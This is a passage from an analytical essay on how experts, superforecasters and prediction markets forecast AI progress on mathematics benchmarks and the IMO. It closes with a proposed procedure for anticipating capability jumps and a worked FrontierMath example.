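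Steinhardt had listed the improvements he could imagine, such as better ways of choosing among attempts, more mathematical text and better prompts, and estimated what each would add. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easily possible, and the real gain was 19. Most of the improvements he listed happened. He had forgotten that newer models are also trained on more text of every kind, and that a new model can get less of one kind of training than an older one. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical training, compared with 26 billion for the largest Minerva.

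This question was easier than the one in 2021, because Minerva had already made its jump and the obvious next steps were to combine its method with other known methods. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH right this time too, but they missed MMLU again. Their middle estimate for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly calculated that merging two existing methods should give about 74%. The actual score was 86.4%.

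### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put similar questions to 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate, and the others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

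| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Some superforecasters probably had outdated information. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had just passed 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed that result, which the AI experts knew about. At least one participant later cited Steinhardt's 2021 contest as a reason not to underestimate progress again.

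Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on the first and less accurate on the second. Across the 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

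Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well. In mid-2021, neither rule would have predicted a MATH score anywhere near 50%.

### The olympiad wager

The best-known forecast about AI and mathematics came out of a November 2021 argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress. They looked for a near-term event they disagreed about and settled on whether an AI system built before the contest would win gold at an IMO between 2022 and 2025, under the contestants' time limits.

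In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an AI at most an 8% chance of winning gold and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano had raised his estimate because the forecast covered four contests, any of which might have an unusually easy set of problems.

He also wrote down in advance what he would conclude. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of world-changing AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt rise in AI abilities from 30% to 50%. If it won without solving the hardest problems, he would raise both by less. He would also take gold as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. Christiano thought it would be little evidence about how well extrapolating trends works, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. He thought it would also be little evidence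 about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people were then working on automated proof.

A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by a factor of 16/8, or 2. Somebody who had trusted both views equally should then give Yudkowsky's 67% and Christiano's 33%. Without a gold medal, the evidence would favour Christiano's view by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1, and the split would be 52% for Christiano's and 48% for Yudkowsky's.

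After OpenAI and Google reached gold level in July 2025, Christiano accepted that the condition had been met. The matching question on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, resolved as yes in December.

So Yudkowsky won the wager, but it settles little of the argument behind it. Neither man had thought gold likely, and a factor of two is modest evidence. The medal also came in the way Christiano had feared, in a year when five of the six problems were easy or of medium difficulty. His other forecast held, though only just. No AI solved the hardest problem under contest conditions in those four years, and two systems earned full marks in 2026. (Google's AlphaProof had solved the final problem of the 2024 contest, but it took days. Under Christiano's rule for picking the hardest problem, a different one counted that year, and AlphaProof failed on it.)

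Other forecasts of the gold medal moved a long way in four years. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reprints the median predicted date as it stood each July:

| Date of forecast | Predicted year of gold |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

Fourteen of the seventeen years disappeared in the twelve months that included Minerva. Traders' confidence then swung in 2025. In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders discussing OpenAI's o3-mini bought at prices above 80%. Yet *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that traders on prediction markets thought gold unlikely shortly before it happened. Being close to the work did not help much. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that a colleague asked him about an IMO gold in his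 first week at OpenAI, and that he thought 2025 "really unlikely".

### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 replied. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The organisers updated two of the starting scores substantially after o3 appeared.

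| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than the 2021 forecast for MATH, though both looked about a year ahead. The main difference is that by the end of 2024, o1 and o3 had already shown what reasoning training could do, so forecasters only had to judge how much further it would go. The 2021 forecasters would have had to foresee a combination of worked steps, voting and better data that nobody had yet put together.

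Respondents to the 2025 survey also followed AI closely and expected fast progress, whereas most of Hypermind's forecasters were generalists. That probably helped the survey respondents, but those among them who expected machines to outdo people at every job before 2030 were about as accurate as the rest.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, because two errors cancelled out. The forecasters started from a score of 24%, which was OpenAI's own figure for o3, but Epoch AI's later run gave only about 10%. They also expected a gain of 16 points, while the gain on Epoch AI's runs was about 30.

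Respondents reasoned that companies train hard for the software repair benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI called these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that scores stopped at about 81%. OpenAI's later audit offers a likely explanation, since a model that failed every problem the audit found seriously flawed could score at most 84%.

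The Cybench forecasts were wrong for different reasons. Some respondents disregarded the existing trend because the benchmark seemed hard. Many also expected companies not to publish high scores on a hacking test, to avoid scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

The largest miss was on revenue. Respondents expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August figure for OpenAI, while Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that higher figure gives only $19.2 billion.

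### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched a new round of the survey, and Manifold's traders bet on some of the same questions. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* shows these prices from May, when the best single model had scored 38%:

| Best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| below 50% | 12% |
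| 50–60% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% |

The price of the top band had been 4% in February as well. OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

Much of this miss, which looks like a repeat of 2021, comes from the correction of the test in June. About 38% of the old Tier 4 problems had fatal errors. A model that solves 97.6% of the sound problems and earns nothing on the faulty ones would have scored about 61% on the old version, within the range traders thought most likely. They may have predicted the old test's score well while badly underestimating the models. Under the market's rules, an updated version of comparable difficulty counts, so traders who knew of the errors could have allowed for a correction.

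Prices caught up quickly once results arrived. In May, traders gave a 16% chance to a score of 80% or more. In June, after Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected test, they put the chance at 98.9%, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*

Experts were also cautious about unsolved problems. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates from 277 experts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

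The hopeful experts pointed to the olympiad medals, to the fact that proofs can be checked, and to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. The doubters replied that a student can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Several noted that models still solved under 10% of Tier 4 problems, and many that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years.

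OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey closed, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. One such event doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong. The doubters were also right that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But their main argument, that current kinds of AI couldn't solve these problems, was wrong.

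Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by a wide margin the following year. She made ten predictions in January 2026 and scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had given an 80% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at that year's IMO, which one did in July. She had given only a 20% chance to an AI writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. She considers that milestone essentially reached, though AI's poor explanations leave some doubt about whether it was strictly met. Progress in organising events and making videos roughly matched her forecasts, and no AI had planned a wedding from start to finish.

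### Errors that recurred

The forecasts' narrow ranges were a bigger problem than their wrong middle estimates. A middle estimate of 12.7% for MATH would have been reasonable if forecasters had also given 50% a serious chance. Log-odds give a better idea of how wide the range should have been. In log-odds, 12.7% is about −1.9, and two units on either side gives a range from about 2% to 52%, which just contains the result. A new test on which researchers have tried few methods needs a range this wide, even though it looks absurd in percentages. Scores had already jumped this way on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, rising from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it.

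Forecasters also stayed too close to the latest score they had seen. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores pulled the less informed forecasts down. The superforecasters who missed Minerva and the survey respondents who started from old revenue figures made the same mistake with outdated numbers, and forecasters still make it with recent ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Almost as soon as the survey closed, the institute saw the newest models' results and judged these figures substantially too low.

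Forecasters' biggest omission was the chance that someone would find a new method. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had expected known methods to score about 12.7%, but had also allowed a one-in-five chance of a much better method, with any score from 10% to 90% then equally likely. The median forecast would hardly have changed, but the chance of a score above 50% would have been 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and the top of a 90% range would have been 70%.

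Several of LEAP's doubters argued that solving a Millennium problem would need "entirely new architectures", and took this as a reason for a low forecast. But new ways of training and using language models had already produced two large jumps in mathematics in the previous four years, neither of which involved a new architecture.

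## How can a forecaster spot the next jump early?

Nobody can say in advance what a new method will be. But outsiders could see several of the conditions for the past jumps before they happened, and a forecaster can look for the same conditions in any subject:

1. Score the subject on the seven-feature checklist.
2. Look for signs that somebody is building an automatic check for it.
3. Measure what models can nearly do already.
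4. Watch other subjects that the same method could improve.
5. Estimate how many of the test's answers are wrong.
6. Forecast the trend, then add a chance of a break.

### Checks that exist and checks on the way

Reinforcement learning can't start without a reliable check and a pass rate above zero, so these two features on the checklist matter most. A forecaster should give a subject that lacks either one a low chance of a jump, however well it does on the rest. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all of which drew heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can verify answers. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much in subjects where answers are harder to check.

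A subject that lacks a good way to check answers today may get one. Signs that this is happening include published problem sets with answer keys, better simulators, libraries of formal statements, and companies paying for training environments, which are software in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded automatically. AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal statements, and Lean's library held a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge released the proof in November 2026. The 68 Erdős conjectures that Epoch AI published in Lean in September 2026 are a newer example, because they let a program check attempts at open research problems.

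These signs are better at showing where a jump could happen than when. The answers to MATH's 7,500 training problems were public from March 2021, but the first prominent model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length came out three and a half years later.

### What models can nearly do

A benchmark score usually comes from one attempt per problem, so it doesn't distinguish a problem that a model solves one time in ten from one that it never solves. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) measured that difference by running GPT-5 on the 290 secret problems in Tiers 1–3, 32 times each. FrontierMath's answers are mostly too long to guess, so a single success shows that the model can find a solution.

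| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one point less than the doubling before, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and every attempt failed. That doesn't prove the problems were out of reach. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and needs about 700 for an even chance of solving it.

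Epoch AI then pooled all the runs it had, from several companies' models. Between them, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that even with more attempts, the same models would solve less than 70%. Models from different companies mostly solved the same problems. The main exception was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, which solved 14 problems that no other system did.

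The share of problems that models had solved at least once was a better guide to the next few months than the latest score. The best single run in October 2025 scored 29%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% five months later. But on Tier 4, the score rose well past the share ever solved. Models had solved eight of the 48 problems, or 17%, by that autumn, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% the following spring. The share ever solved shows how far the score could rise if models only became more reliable, and new abilities can raise it further. Epoch AI suggests checking, after each new record, how many of the newly solved problems an earlier model had solved at least once.

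Expensive results are a similar signal, because the price of a given score falls quickly. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems within the benchmark's $300 limit and 7% with larger budgets, so a score of 7% within the limit would be unsurprising in 2027.

Researchers' own reports of using AI can also be an early signal. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, just before the announcements about Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes problem. Some of that rise may have come from researchers disclosing AI use more often, but 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

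### Predicting large models from small ones

Pass rates are no help when every existing model scores at the level of guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from such models. If a small model trains briefly on examples of a task (fine-tuning), its score starts to rise at an earlier stage of pretraining than it would otherwise. More examples move the starting point earlier still. Their method has four steps:

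1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its pretraining.
2. Fine-tune the copies on different numbers of examples of the task.
3. For each number of examples, find the pretraining loss at which the score begins to rise.
4. Fit a curve to those points and extend it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a larger model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

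The curve is E = k × (log D)^α + C, where E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. Snell and colleagues fitted it using only copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predictions came close to the loss at which scores actually began to rise.

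The method worked only up to about four times ahead in pretraining computation on MMLU and GSM8K, and about two times ahead on a test of common sense and a test of grammar. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for training falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a fourfold lead gives about nine months' warning and a twofold lead gives between four and five, or less if companies also spend more on computing.

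Snell and colleagues also made a prediction for a task that no model in Meta's Llama 2 series could do. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of a set of hard programming problems. They predicted that a model trained in the same way would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no such model to test this on.

The method would have missed the jump of 2024 because it describes a model only by its pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, so it would have predicted the same score for both. Snell and colleagues warn that it may not work for models trained in a different way. It suits gains that come from larger base models, but a forecaster can use the idea without fitting the curve. If a few hundred examples raise a current model's score well above guessing, the skill will probably emerge soon.

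### Neighbouring subjects and the capabilities index

Progress in a neighbouring subject is useful evidence if the same method could work in both. Theoretical computer science, for example, followed mathematics within months because models could write proofs for both and Lean could check them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two examples of models showing skills that extend beyond their training material. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that companies are unlikely to have trained on. They also do nearly as well on MirrorCode, the program-copying test, in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI doesn't know how far such gains extend to work that is hard to check.

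A faster pace across many subjects would raise the odds for each of them, and Epoch AI's capabilities index is the best public tool for noticing one. The idea resembles chess ratings, which can apply to puzzles as well as players. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the formula that links them is

log-odds of the score = α × (C − D)

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimated capabilities and difficulties from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the tests overlap, the index can keep rising after any single test saturates. It makes sense to extend trends in log-odds because, under the formula, steady growth in capability produces steady growth in the log-odds of a score.

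Epoch AI tested how soon the index would show a change of pace by simulating a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. A program looked for the point where a bent line fitted the scores better than a straight one, and flagged a change if the second part was steep enough. With moderate noise in the scores, it detected the doubling within two to three months.

However, the program also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. Suppose the chance of a real doubling was 10% before the alarm, and the program never misses one. An alarm then raises that chance to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or about 23%. That justifies a closer look but is hardly enough to announce a jump.

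In the real data, the trend line fits best with a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. That is just short of the twofold rise Epoch AI had set as its threshold. A forecaster who extended the existing trend in September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, would have somewhat underestimated progress over the following year.

The index averages dozens of tests, so a jump in one subject may hardly move it. It also probably overstates how hard the newest tests are, because few models have scored well on them yet. Forecast scores on a new, hard test should therefore be a little higher than the index implies.

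### Errors in the test

Published estimates of benchmark error rates have been much too low. When Epoch AI estimated the limit for FrontierMath in October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. The audit the next year found errors in 42%. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held back scores on the software repair test SWE-bench Verified, because other analyses put the error rate between 5% and 10%. OpenAI later found serious flaws in at least 16% of the problems.

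When every company's models fail a problem, its answer key may be wrong, or the problem may be very hard. Extra attempts don't help in either case. Only somebody who can read the problems can tell which it is, so for a secret test a forecaster has to guess what share of these problems have wrong answer keys.

A forecaster can also compare a model's scores on problems its developer has seen and problems it hasn't. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI reported GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on both parts. On Tiers 1–3 it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see in full and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4 the figures were 25% and 55%. Either difference could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that access helped.

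Forecasters should also know the highest score a test allows. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks, has a maximum average score of about 1.82, yet some people in the 2025 survey forecast higher scores.

### Adding a chance of a break

AI scores in mathematics had two clear breaks between March 2021 and the end of 2025. Minerva raised the best MATH score by 2.6 units of log-odds in 2022, and o1 raised the AIME score by about 3 units in 2024. That is a rate of about 0.4 breaks a year. If breaks come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is about a third.

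A one-third chance of a jump each year is probably too high for most subjects, because mathematics is in this record only because it jumped. I would use about 20% a year for a subject with a good way to check answers and a pass rate above zero, and 5% for one that lacks either. These are judgments, but a rough estimate is better than leaving the possibility of a jump out of the forecast.

### A worked example: FrontierMath in 2026

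In January 2026, a forecaster could see that the best score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 had risen from 24% to 40.7% during 2025, a gain of about 0.78 in log-odds (from −1.15 to −0.38). Another year at the same pace would bring the log-odds to 0.40, or a score of 60%. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version, and by October the best score was about 94%, 34 points above the forecast.

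One avoidable mistake was starting from OpenAI's score of 24% for o3, when Epoch AI's own tests gave about 10%. From 10%, the log-odds rose by 1.8 in eight months. About 0.2 of that rise probably came from Epoch AI's more generous token limit, which had raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. The remaining 1.6 is equivalent to 2.4 a year. Extending that pace gives 89% for the end of 2026, using only information that was public in January.

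The capabilities index would also have helped. That month, Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she expected the index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. A value of 169 implied a score of about 85% on Tiers 1–3, but she guessed 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a test. The index was at 166 in mid-September, so that part of her forecast was on course.

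The other mistake was to trust the test. The June update corrected or removed 43% of the problems in these tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The table keeps the original starting score of 24% and, as with GPT-5.4 Pro's scores, corrects for faulty problems by assuming that models earned nothing on them.

| Share of problems assumed faulty | Where the figure comes from | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
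|---|---|---|
| 0% | simple trend | 60% |
| 10% | Epoch AI's allowance, October 2025 | 65% |
| 33% | Epoch AI's notice, May 2026 | 81% |
| 43% | final count, June 2026 | 89% |

In January, a careful forecaster could have justified the second row but not the last two, because outsiders couldn't read the problems and Epoch AI had not yet found most of the errors.

Fixing either mistake alone brings the forecast to 89%. Fixing both brings it to about 98%, which is slightly too high, perhaps because the last few problems are harder or because progress slowed. The procedure could therefore have closed most of the gap between the forecast and the actual score without anyone knowing about the errors. The 60% forecast was about right for the original test, because a model that scores 94% on the sound problems and zero on the faulty ones would have scored 54% on it, or 63% if only a third of the problems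 were faulty.

Allowing for a break would have helped too. A forecaster who kept the 60% forecast but gave a one-in-three chance to a break of 2.6 units would have put a third of the probability on a score around 95%.

### A forecast for learning from experience

All the jumps in mathematics came from changes developers made to how they trained or ran the models. People also improve at a task by repeating it, but models have so far been poor at this. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, launched in July 2026, tests this skill by having a model play a long, complicated board game repeatedly. The model's parameters stay frozen, so it can improve only by keeping track of what it has learned, for example in notes. In August, Epoch AI reported that models play reasonably well from the start but improve little or not at all with practice.

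The skill looks promising on the checklist. A game's rules determine the result, a computer can run many games, and a developer could reward a model for doing better on its tenth attempt than on its first. The main weakness is that each campaign is long, so feedback is slow. Models have already improved at puzzles from an unfamiliar game, but nobody has published a clear gain from practice on EBR-bench.

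An inexpensive way to test how near the skill is would be to give a model good strategy notes written by an experienced player. If its results improved, the model could already use lessons and would only have to learn to write them. If its results didn't improve, the skill would probably be further away.

The forecast is a 57% chance that, by 31 December 2027, Epoch AI will have published an EBR-bench result in which at least one model does better in its later games than in its first ones, by more than the reported margin of error. It assumes a one-in-three chance of a jump like the one in mathematics, because many developers want this skill and it is easy to check. A clear gain is 90% likely if there is a jump and 40% likely from general improvement if there isn't, which gives 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57. If no new model has shown a gain by the end of June 2027, the chance should fall to about 40%.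 If Epoch AI publishes no further results, the forecast doesn't count.

### Where the procedure is weak

The procedure rests on very few cases. Two clear breaks in one subject are too few to give a reliable yearly rate, and the next break may have a different cause from either. People also chose the checklist's features after seeing which subjects had jumped, so matching those subjects doesn't test it. A real test would be to score many subjects now, publish the scores, and later compare them with what happens.

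A separate problem is that companies keep some results secret, so they see a jump before anybody else. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled. Its figure was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. METR said that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. An outsider using the public index needs two or three months of scores after the models come out to detect such a change.
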